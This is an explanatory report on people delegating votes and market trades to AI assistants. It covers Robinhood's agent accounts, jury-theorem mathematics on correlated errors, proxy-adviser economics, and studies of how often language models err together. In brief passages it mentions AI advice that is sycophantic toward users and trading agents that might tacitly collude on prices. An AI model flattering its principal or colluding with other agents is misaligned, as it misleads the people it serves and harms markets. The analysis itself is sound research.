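# Delegating votes and market positions to personal AI assistants

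## How votes and prices pool information, and where AI delegates act today

An AI delegate is an AI system that votes or trades for a person, following either instructions or what it has learned about that person's preferences. The person is its principal, and the company that supplies the delegate, or the model it runs on, is its provider. Some small investors already let such systems buy and sell shares for them. JPMorgan built an AI tool called Proxy IQ to help it vote the shares it manages, and a few online organisations that make decisions by vote have tried AI delegates.

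One person who delegates a vote or a small investment to an AI assistant has almost no effect beyond their own affairs. The concern arises when many people do so. Elections, shareholder votes and markets are aggregation mechanisms, procedures that turn many individual choices into one result. They work partly because many people judge separately and their mistakes offset one another. If a large share of those people use delegates that run on a few models from a few companies, the same number of votes or orders will reflect fewer separate judgements.

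### How a majority and a price combine judgements

Suppose a town must choose between two flood barriers, one that will hold and one that will fail, and each resident has a 60% chance of picking the sound one. If three residents decide separately and go with their majority, they choose correctly about 65% of the time. With 101 residents, the figure is about 98%. Each resident is still as likely to be wrong as before, but because they make their mistakes separately, the wrong votes in a large group seldom outnumber the right ones.

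This works only if each resident is right more than half the time and their mistakes are at least partly unrelated. If each is right less than half the time, a bigger crowd is more likely to be wrong. If all 101 residents follow the same adviser, who is right 70% of the time, each votes better than before, but the town does worse because its majority is now also right only 70% of the time. Real voters read the same newspapers and talk to the same neighbours, so their errors overlap, but only partly, and the remaining errors can still cancel out.

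Market prices also pool information. A trader who thinks a share is worth $55 buys it at $50, and one who thinks it is worth $46 sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance, so the resulting price reflects all the traders' estimates, weighted roughly by the money behind each. One trader may have noticed that a retailer's shops are full and another that its main supplier has fallen behind, and their orders move the price without either having to tell anyone. Each order reflects its trader's mistakes as well as knowledge, but mistakes in opposite directions offset each other. If every trader takes the same estimate from the same source, and that estimate is $5 too high, there are no opposing mistakes to bring the price back down.

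In a market, anyone who spots a shared error can make money by trading against it, in whatever size they can afford. Elections lack this remedy, because even the best-informed voter has only one vote. Correcting a price this way takes traders with a separate source of information, enough capital, and the patience to wait until the price corrects. But markets are also vulnerable to many people trading at once. Ten thousand sell orders in one minute can push a share's price well below what any of the sellers thought it was worth, whereas ten thousand ballots count the same whether they arrive in a minute or over a week.

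### Votes on facts and votes on preferences

The vote on the flood barriers has a right answer, even if the town learns it only when the river rises. Whether to spend the town's money on a barrier or a swimming pool depends partly on what residents want, so nobody can be wrong about it in the way an engineer can be wrong about a barrier. A delegate can still be wrong about what its own principal wants.

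Delegates' mistakes can reverse a majority if all the delegates lean the same way. Suppose 60% of residents want the pool, everyone uses a delegate, and the delegates misread what one resident in five wants. If they misread both camps at the same rate, the majority shrinks to 56% and the pool still wins. If they misread only people who want the pool, its vote drops to 40% and it loses.

Delegates voting on a question of fact should be judged by how often they are right and how much their errors overlap. On a question of preference, the test is whether each delegate faithfully reports what its principal wants. Agreement among delegates is not a defect in itself, because if seven in ten residents want the pool, seven in ten delegates should vote for it.

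Most real votes combine a judgment of fact with a preference. A shareholder voting on a chief executive's pay is guessing whether the package will keep a good manager and also expressing a view of what pay is decent. Prices depend more on judgments of fact, because a company's earnings eventually show who was right, but orders also reflect needs that market data can't reveal, such as cash for a house next spring. Delegation can help with both. Few small shareholders read the long documents that companies send before their annual meetings, and a competent delegate could cast informed votes for those who don't.

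### Degrees of delegation

People can hand over more or less of a decision to an assistant. The assistant may only summarize the ballot papers or the company's accounts, leaving the principal to judge and act. It may also make a recommendation, which the principal is free to ignore. In action with approval, the assistant prepares the vote or order and submits it once the principal agrees. Under standing authority, the principal sets goals and limits in advance, and the assistant acts within them, perhaps for months, without asking again.

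This scale records who acts, which is a poor guide to whose judgement lies behind the act. A person who follows every recommendation adds no more information to an election than one who granted standing authority, even though the first fills in the ballot by hand. Even summaries can bring many people to the same view if they all omit the same inconvenient fact. By contrast, a customer who tells a delegate to buy $200 of a particular share has made the whole judgement and delegated only the placing of the order. Approval falls between these cases. It lets the principal stop a trade, but the veto adds information only when the principal has their own grounds for using it.

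### Four risks

**Correlated choices.** Delegates that run on the same model, or on models trained in similar ways, may make the same mistake on the same question. Error correlation measures the degree to which participants are wrong on the same questions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). In markets, correlated errors can produce correlated trading, in which many traders act alike because they copy one another or share a source or a model.

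**Loss of independent information.** An independent signal is information or judgement that a participant adds and others do not already supply. For example, a shopper may notice that a chain's shelves are empty. If the shopper's delegate trades only on published data, the price won't reflect that observation, even if the delegate is a better investor than the shopper.

Delegates that meet repeatedly in a market may start keeping prices or profits above the competitive level. Economists call this tacit collusion when it happens without an explicit agreement.

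A company that supplies many AI delegates can shift many votes or trades at once by changing the model, its default settings or the data it draws on. It may do this in its own interest, or by accident in a routine update.

### Robinhood's agent accounts

Ordinary investors can already delegate trades to AI agents. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood, an American brokerage with about 29 million customers, began letting them connect AI agents of their choice (*Robinhood is Now Open to Agents*, 2026). The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agents can look up a portfolio's value and buying power, help with investing, and place orders.

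Robinhood's first version was a trial limited to shares. The customer opens a separate account, and the agent can use only the money in it. The app notifies the customer of every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time. Within those limits, the agent can place orders without the customer's input on each one. Robinhood said that it did not control, supervise or audit these outside agents, and that customers were responsible for any losses. Agents can now also place options and cryptocurrency orders, according to Finder, a site that compares financial products.

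One use Robinhood suggested in May was an agent for an investor who believes in semiconductors. The agent would build a portfolio, watch for new companies and analysts' upgrades, and regularly rebalance "toward the strongest opportunities". The customer chooses the theme, but the agent decides which opportunities are strongest. If thousands of customers give the same theme to the same model, those decisions could cause their orders to converge.

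On 29 September, at its annual event in Houston, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which are built into its app and need no technical set-up. The customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account and picks a model. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, watched a demonstration in which the choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Three models from two companies is a small selection for millions of customers. Robinhood made Luna, the cheaper of the two OpenAI models, free until the end of the year and charged the standard rate for the others, which gives customers a reason to choose the same model.

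The agents also start with the same information. Robinhood says each agent has default access to the customer's portfolio and to the dozens of market data sources that outside agents use. Customers can add specialist feeds from outside companies, mostly for $5 to $10 a month, on subjects such as weather forecasts, congressional share trading and social media chatter. These feeds could make the agents' information more varied if customers choose different ones, but if many customers choose the same feed, their agents could all act on the same rumour at the same time.

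Accounts of the September launch differ on timing. Roberts reported that every customer would have access that week, while Robinhood described the agents as "coming soon" to eligible customers in the United States. On the company's results call on 27 October, its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said agents could now trade inside the app, though the feature was at an early stage, according to the Chinese translation in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

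By default, the customer reviews each trade before the agent places it, which is action with approval. The customer can switch off this trade approval setting at any time, and Robinhood's agreement for people testing the agent warns that the agent can then trade real money without asking for confirmation each time. A feature called Loops would let a customer turn a strategy into a standing instruction, such as checking the market every morning and trading when certain conditions hold, which is close to pure standing authority. Robinhood had not yet released Loops in September, and its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, lists continuous and scheduled trading as still to come.

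By 29 September, over 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts, about 0.5% of the total, all through the more technical route that opened in May. This count doesn't measure how much trading customers delegate to agents. Each account starts empty, and its owner may never fund it, may use the agent only for research, or may approve each order after thinking it through.

Robinhood also reported that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described this as agents "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, which is a much larger claim. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for several tasks, including finding a company's ticker symbol, checking whether a share is tradable, simulating an order and placing a real one. A single purchase might involve several tool uses, and an afternoon of research might involve hundreds without leading to a purchase. Across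 150,000 accounts, the figure averages almost 200 uses per account per day, which is far more plausible for look-ups than for trades.

The amount of money agents manage is a better guide. According to 金融界, Tenev said on the October call that agent accounts held more than $250 million. Customers' assets across the whole platform were close to $400 billion, so agents managed roughly one dollar in 1,600. The average agent account would hold about $1,500, so customers seem to be experimenting with agents rather than trusting them with their retirement savings.

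Robinhood's figures do not include a share of trading, which the share of assets may understate. Finder attributes to Robinhood a count of about 200,000 accounts, which is either later or more loosely defined, and more than $1.6 billion in notional trading volume (the total face value of the trades). If that volume covers roughly May to the autumn, the money in the accounts changed hands about six times. To judge the effect on how markets pool information, we would need to know how many of those trades customers chose or approved and how many the agents originated under standing authority, which the volume figure does not show.

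Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as other companies that already let customers connect their own agents. Roberts also raises the possibility that trading agents might confer and move together into or out of an asset. They could do the same without conferring if they used the same model and data and had similar instructions. Responsibility for the result is unsettled. According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting an agent is not financial advice and that a customer who acts on its suggestions is in much the same position as one who asked the internet or a friend. Regulators have begun to respond. For now, these accounts involve too little money for a shared mistake to have much effect on a large company's share price, but Tenev told investors in October that use of the agents and trading through them were both accelerating.

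## The mathematics of shared advice in votes and markets

The flood-barrier vote follows a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) states it for an odd number n of independent jurors, each with the same probability p of voting for the correct verdict. If p is above one half and below 1, the probability that the majority is correct rises with n and approaches 1.

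Later versions of the theorem allow jurors to differ in competence, as long as the average stays above one half, but the independence assumption is much harder to drop.

In 1992 Krishna Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes. Score each vote 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let d be the expected number of correct votes minus half the electorate, and let σ² be the variance of the number of correct votes. In the form that Arrhenius and Markström give, the majority is right with a probability of at least

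d² / (σ² + d²)

When voters tend to be wrong together, σ² grows and the guarantee weakens; the reverse happens when one voter's mistake makes another's less likely. In the extreme case, a bare majority, chosen at random each time, is right on every ballot, so the group is never wrong even though each voter is barely better than a coin toss. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) adds that, in Ladha's analysis, negative dependence between groups can help even when some voters are poorly informed. The formula gives only a lower bound. For 1,001 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time, it guarantees that the majority is right at least 91% of the time, while the true figure is 99.9%.

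Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. The tension is especially clear with an AI delegate, because the same good advice that makes each voter more reliable also makes the voters' errors more alike.

### How many voters a correlated crowd is worth

A single vote that is correct with probability p has variance p(1 − p). If every pair of votes has error correlation r, each pair has covariance r × p(1 − p). The variance of the total adds up the n individual variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

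p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

For m independent voters the variance of the mean is just p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of voters, which is how many independent voters would carry as much information as the correlated group:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 voters and r = 0.2, the effective number of voters, m, is 1,000/200.8, or about 5. Adding more voters barely raises m because it cannot exceed 1/r, so a million voters with the same correlation also give an m of about 5.

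The formula can also be used to estimate the average error correlation from the number of independent votes a group effectively supplies. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites an audit in which nine AI judges supplied the equivalent of about two independent votes, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.44.

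The effective number measures how much the share of correct votes varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of three advisers, each right 70% of the time. All three are right on half the questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none is right on 20%. The correlation is about 0.52, so the effective number is only about one and a half independent votes. Yet their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than the majority of three equally accurate independent advisers (78.4%). Most correlated groups do worse than independent ones, but how much worse depends on more than the correlation.

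### A thousand voters and one model

If 1,001 independent voters are each right 55% of the time, about 551 vote correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls more than three standard deviations below the average, so it is right about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose that 100 of these voters start copying an AI model that is right 70% of the time. When the model is right, the correct side is almost certain to win. When the model is wrong, the correct side needs 501 votes from the other 901 people. It gets 496 on average, and reaches 501 or more about 37% of the time. The majority is now right with probability 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.37, or about 81%.

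With 200 followers, the remaining 801 voters supply about 441 correct votes on average. They almost never reach the 501 needed for a majority without the followers' votes, so the group is right only when the model is right, which is 70% of the time. Following the model raises each follower's accuracy from 55% to 70% and the average number of correct votes from 551 to 581, but it also raises the group's chance of making the wrong choice from one in a thousand to 30%.

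A very small correlation is enough to do this. With 100 followers, only about 1% of voter pairs consist of two followers, so the average correlation across the electorate is about 0.01. The effective-number formula gives about 92 voters, but 92 independent voters with the same average competence would be right close to 90% of the time, not 81%. The formula overestimates the effective number of voters here because all 100 followers make their errors on the same ballot.

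Suppose a share f of a very large electorate follows a model that is wrong, and the other voters are each right 55% of the time. Correct votes then make up 0.55 × (1 − f) of the total. This is more than half only while f is below 1 in 11, so the chance of a correct majority falls sharply at that point.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) reaches the same threshold in a more general setting, where each voter follows an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise votes on their own judgement. As the electorate grows, the probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 if π is below Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is the margin by which voters judging alone favour the right option over the wrong one. If those voters are right 55% of the time, Δp is 0.10 and π must be below 1/11; if they are right 70% of the time, Δp is 0.40 and π must be below 2/7.

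Karge also shows that if the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². At the 1-in-11 threshold, the correlation is 1/121, which is less than 0.01. When individual judgement is only slightly better than chance, a correlation too small for most surveys to detect can remove the theorem's guarantee.

### Several models, better models and worse voters

The damage shrinks quickly if the followers split among models that err independently. In the table below, each model is right 70% of the time and everyone else 55% of the time.

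| How the 1,001 voters decide | Average correct votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 551 | 99.9% |
| 50 follow one model | 558 | 98% |
| 100 follow one model | 566 | 81% |
| 200 follow one model | 581 | 70% |
| 200 split equally between two models | 581 | 91% |
| 200 split equally among four models | 581 | 93% |
| 200 split equally among ten models | 581 | 99% |

Adding a second model gives the largest gain, because one correct bloc is usually enough for the other voters to carry the ballot. The gain depends on the models making different mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 91% falls to about 80%. The correlation between real models' errors has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the number of brands on the market.

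Different models may also read the same data. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors share one body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Trading agents that start with the same market data are in a similar position, even when their owners pick different models.

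With 200 followers, the majority is right almost exactly as often as the shared model, so a model that is right 90% of the time produces a majority that is right about 90% of the time. The model would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time for its followers' majority to do better than the independent electorate.

That standard is demanding only because the independent electorate was so accurate. Eleven independent voters who are each right 55% of the time reach the correct decision only 63% of the time, so they would do better to follow a model that is right 70% of the time. Once there are about 30 voters, independent voting becomes more accurate than following the model.

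The mathematical case for shared delegates is strongest when voters are systematically misled and most of them get the question wrong. If each of the 1,001 voters is right only 45% of the time, their majority is right in fewer than one ballot in a thousand. If 200 of them instead follow the model that is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time.

Real voters already share sources, which also changes the comparison. Suppose that 200 of the 1,001 voters follow a newspaper that is right 60% of the time, and the rest vote independently and are each right 55% of the time. The majority is then right about 60% of the time. If all 200 readers switch to the AI model, the figure rises to 70%. If only half of them switch, and the newspaper and the model err independently, it rises to about 88%. A new shared source can therefore help by offsetting the errors of an old one, but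 it loses this benefit as everyone adopts it.

### Delegates whose principals want different things

The analysis so far has assumed that all followers of a model vote the same way. Personal delegates would often vote differently, because the people they represent weigh the same facts differently. Suppose each resident of the town wants a flood barrier only if the chance of a serious flood exceeds a personal threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 50%. If the true chance is 35% and residents have accurate information, 62.5% of them would support the barrier.

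If every delegate takes its estimate from a model that puts the chance at 25%, support drops to 37.5% and the barrier loses. If residents instead make their own estimates, half of them ten points too low and half ten points too high, support stays at 62.5%. The vote is never unanimous because residents' values vary, but that variation doesn't correct the error in the shared estimate. It also makes the error harder to notice, since a 37.5% to 62.5% result looks like ordinary disagreement.

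Delegates might also differ because they tell their principals what they want to hear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that AI advice is sycophantic and that this pushes people's choices apart, but that the advice still makes choices converge on balance because the information it provides has a larger effect than the flattery.

### Why people would choose the shared signal anyway

*Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2016) shows why shareholders may not do their own research even if shared advice makes the group's decisions worse. The paper studies proxy advisers, firms that tell investors how to vote their shares, but its reasoning applies to any shared recommendation.

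A company has an odd number of shareholders with one share each. They vote by majority on a proposal that is equally likely to raise or lower the value of every share by one unit. Before the vote, an adviser sets a fee for its recommendation, which is right with some known probability. Each shareholder then decides whether to buy the recommendation, pay for private research, do both or do neither. All the shareholders want the same thing, and the adviser has no bias.

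A shareholder's vote changes the outcome only when the others are evenly split, so a shareholder choosing between an adviser's recommendation and private research asks which is more likely to be right in that case. In Malenko and Malenko's simplest example, the two cost the same, and all the other shareholders either follow the adviser or have no information. The remaining shareholder can't learn from an even split among them whether the adviser is right, and so buys the advice if it is even slightly more accurate than private research, however many others have already bought it.

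Suppose there are 25 shareholders, private research is right 65% of the time, and the advice is right 70% of the time. If they all do research, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If they all buy the advice, the majority is right 70% of the time, even though each shareholder has picked the more accurate source. A shareholder who does private research benefits all the others by adding an independent signal, but nobody pays for it.

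Malenko and Malenko find that the adviser's presence lowers the company's value unless its advice is sufficiently precise. Cheaper advice can lower the value further, because it draws more shareholders away from research. In the published version, Malenko and Malenko (2019) say that very precise advice may be underused, because a monopolist may price it so high that only some shareholders buy it. AI delegates seem more likely to be too cheap than too expensive, at least while providers are competing for users, so they are closer to the case where cheap advice discourages research.

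The result also depends on what people would have done without the advice. Malenko and Malenko note that if shareholders would never have done any research, the adviser can't crowd it out, and even imprecise advice helps. That condition probably holds for many small investors, but is less likely to hold for the large funds that still employ their own analysts.

In *When do proxy advisors improve corporate decisions?*, Buechel, Mechtenberg and Wagner (2026) dispute the crowding-out result by starting from a different situation, in which the board makes its own recommendation and is at least as well informed as any single shareholder. In their analysis, shareholders without an adviser approve whatever the board proposes. An adviser can change this if its advice arrives early enough for shareholders to investigate afterwards.

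Suppose the board and the adviser are each right 70% of the time, and private research is right 60% of the time. If the board and the adviser agree, they are right about 84% of the time, and one contrary piece of research wouldn't change a sensible shareholder's mind. If they disagree, the odds are even and a sensible shareholder would follow the research, so this is when research is worth paying for.

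How relevant this result is to AI delegates depends on how much authority the principal delegates. A delegate that recommends a vote and flags a conflict with the board leaves the principal time to look into it, but one with standing authority votes immediately, so the principal doesn't do the extra research.

The problem also arises without voting. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled what they called algorithmic monoculture with two firms that hire from the same applicants, one after the other. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, whereas its own evaluator might have spotted a strong applicant whom the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for a broad class of ranking errors, the algorithm can be accurate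 enough that each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, yet when both use it they hire worse people on average than if neither did.

### The parallel argument for prices

Correlated errors limit the accuracy of prices in the same way. Suppose 10,000 traders estimate a share's value, each with a typical error of $5, and the price is the average of their estimates. The price is typically off by 5 cents if their errors are independent, but by about $2.24 if the errors have a correlation of 0.2. Adding any number of traders would barely reduce that larger error. Experimenters can use simulated markets to check whether risk has a similar minimum.

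Markets, however, reward people who correct such an error. In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed a market in which traders can either pay to learn something about an asset's return or infer what they can from its price. If the price already reflected everything the informed traders knew, nobody would pay for information. But then the price would contain no information, and paying for it would be profitable again. The market settles where the price reflects only part of what informed traders know, so that the gain from research just covers its cost.

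As a result, when traders give up their own research, prices become less accurate and the remaining researchers earn more. In Malenko and Malenko's example, by contrast, the last shareholder makes the same choice however many others follow the adviser. Malenko and Malenko say that selling information to voters differs from selling it to traders because voters share an interest while traders compete, and because voters care mostly about the case in which their own vote is decisive.

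The mathematics is more reassuring for markets than for elections, with two reservations. First, in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, prices are not fully accurate even when the market works well, because traders need a return on the research they pay for. Second, the argument concerns information that people buy, whereas the shopper who noticed the empty shelves learned about them for free. If the shopper's delegate doesn't trade on that observation, a professional will pay to rediscover it only if the expected profit covers the cost.

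### Choosing the delegate with the best average

People will probably choose delegates by overall record, such as an average score on a test. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. Liquid democracy lets each voter vote directly or pass the vote to someone else. In the paper's analysis, people delegate before a public event, such as an audit or a misleading report, and vote after it. The event's effect on reliability varies from voter to voter.

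In the first example, a good report and a bad report are equally likely. Ordinary voters are right 60% of the time after either one. One voter is always right after a good report but right only 40% of the time after a bad one. This voter is right 70% of the time on average, so everybody delegates to them. The group is then also right 70% of the time, whereas under direct voting its chance of being right would have approached 100% as the electorate grew.

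Much of that loss comes from concentration alone. A delegate who was right 70% of the time after either report would have produced the same overall figure. The uneven record adds a bad state in which the whole electorate is right only 40% of the time.

The second example shows that a group can decide better when voters delegate to people with lower average accuracy. Half the voters are steady, and are right 60% of the time in both states. The other half are uneven, and are right 30% of the time in one state and always in the other, an average of 65%. Under direct voting, the group gets the first state wrong and the second right. If each uneven voter delegates to a different steady voter, the group becomes nearly certain to be right in both states.

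Gilbert and colleagues propose, among other rules, delegating only to someone who is better by a set margin in every state. This rule is safe but may permit very little delegation, and it assumes that someone can certify how each delegate performs in each state. An average test score can't show this for an AI model, especially when the model faces a misleading report that nobody has seen yet.

### Too little disagreement as a warning sign

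Independent voters should disagree quite often, even when they are good. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often a panel of K independent advisers, each right with probability p, will show "visible dissent", meaning at least two votes on each side. With q = 1 − p, the probability is

1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the probability that at most one adviser is right and the probability that at most one is wrong. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel still splits on about 61% of questions. If the advisers are less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel is more likely to split than to have a correct majority. With advisers who are 70% accurate, this first happens at a panel size of 14.

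Sasahara and colleagues say a panel has a "dissent deficit" when it splits less often than the formula predicts. In their simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, independent panels split on about 95% of questions, panels with a moderate shared influence on 82.5%, and panels with a strong one on 63%. Shared influence also makes unanimity less trustworthy. All 14 independent advisers would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions, but under the strong shared influence all 14 were wrong about once in 66.

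The deficit is only a clue, because a panel will also agree more than expected if the questions are easy or if some advisers are much better than others. Sasahara and colleagues construct a positively correlated panel of four that splits more often than an independent one (40% of the time against 26%). They have not yet tried the method on real panels, and it needs an outside estimate of the advisers' accuracy.

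When only a minority of a large electorate delegates, the margin is more informative than the presence of dissent. If all 1,001 voters are independent, the correct side wins with about 55% of the vote, give or take 1.6 points. If 200 of them follow one model instead, the correct side gets about 64% when the model is right and 44% when it is wrong. The wrong side then wins with 56%, slightly more than the correct side would get among independent voters. That result would look normal on its own, and the swings would show only over a series of votes.

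### When a vote only adds up preferences

Most of these results assume that one option is right. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a later version of *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. If the town is choosing between a swimming pool and a library purely by taste, p has no meaning, and neither Condorcet's theorem nor Ladha's bound applies. The effective number of voters also loses its interpretation, since a thousand people who all want a pool are highly correlated but still deserve a thousand votes. Malenko and Malenko's crowding-out does not arise, because there is no hidden fact for private research to uncover. The dissent deficit no longer works as a warning, since delegates may agree simply because their principals do.

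Errors in reading the principals still matter, especially when they mostly affect one side, and very few can change the result of a close vote. If 52% of people want the pool, it will lose if delegates misread just 4% of its supporters as opponents.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gives some idea of how well language models match voters to parties. The recommendation agreed with an expert model's for just under 70% of respondents, and it risked a poor match between the voter's views and the party in just over 10% of cases. In a two-way vote, if assistants wrongly switched 10% of one side's voters to the other side and made no errors in the opposite direction, they could overturn any majority for the first side below about 55.6%. The direction of the errors therefore matters at least as much as their frequency.

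A delegate also depends on what its principal tells it. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model this as a game between two people. Each has a preferred position on a scale and chooses how much to reveal to an AI representative. The representative starts from a default view of what people in general want and moves towards its principal's position as it learns more. The group's decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Each person wants the decision to be close to their own position, but explaining themselves takes effort.

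People reveal less to their representatives when they agree with each other than when they disagree, though they don't reveal everything in either case. Suppose the default is 0 and both people want 3. With the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, each relies partly on the other to do the explaining and reveals only enough to move their representative two thirds of the way, so the decision is 2. If one wants 3 and the other wants −3, they compete, and each moves their representative eight ninths of the way. The two positions cancel out, and the decision is 0, the same as if they had met in person.

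Chen and colleagues find that when two people use representatives, the outcome's combined distance from what each wants is never smaller than when they take part directly. Representatives can still leave the pair better off if taking part directly is burdensome enough. One person may gain while the other loses, and the one who gains is usually the one whose tastes were already closer to the default.

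The game has only two players and an averaging rule, so it isn't a theory of elections. But the free-riding would get worse in a bigger group. If the same equations are extended to n people who all want 3, the benefit of explaining one's preferences shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 18 or more people, nobody reveals anything, and the decision stays at the default of 0 even though everyone wants 3. A delegate that has already learned its principal's tastes from years of other tasks would largely avoid this, since the principal would have little left to explain. A new delegate would start from its provider's default.

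## Measurements of how often AI models err together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared many AI models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions to find out how often the models make the same mistakes. They used data from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

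Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, random picks would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

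When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or were more accurate. On Helm, the match rate was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 2 points higher when they shared a company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increases were about 5 points for accuracy and nearly 7 for a shared company. More accurate models matched more often even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

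The data don't show why better models err more alike. Good models rarely choose absurd options, so when two of them are wrong, they may both have picked the one plausible wrong answer. Models trained on the same web pages may also learn the same misconceptions. Or the answer key may be wrong, so that two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing a mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as doubtful, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so wrong answer keys were not the main source of the shared error.

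The match rate can't go directly into the effective-number formula. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A yes-or-no vote has only one wrong answer, so what matters there is how often both models are wrong on the same question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can affect a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

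Greater accuracy can still outweigh the drawbacks of similarity. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers used AI models to rank applicants. They hired the best people when each used one of the newest models, even though those models were more alike than a random selection of models.

### From correlation to effective votes

Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit of AI judges, Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of the 100 people who had labelled the pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas the majority of nine independent judges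 with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. Rewording the instructions or adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

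Kohli estimates that similar panels of people would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. This comparison somewhat favors people because the human majority defines the right answer, so a misconception that most people share can't count as a human error.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated the correlation between the models' underlying leanings, before these became yes or no votes. For openly downloadable models from different families, it averaged about 0.6. This is a different scale from Kohli's. If two models are each right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 between their leanings corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between their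 errors, so the two studies nearly agree.

Li and Hai's formula also gives the error that remains no matter how many models vote. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote of unlimited models would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model. Across most of the range of correlations they measured, between 21% and 90% of a single model's error would remain.

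Many customers of a brokerage may pick the same model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The copies traded in a simulated market on which of two answers to a question was correct. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies were equivalent to hardly more. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

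Begin and colleagues attribute much of this to preference tuning, a late stage of training that steers a model towards the kinds of answers its raters prefer. They compared versions of the same model before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one, whose accuracy also rose by ten points. None of the test questions were about future events, so "forecasters" is a loose term for the copies. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation.

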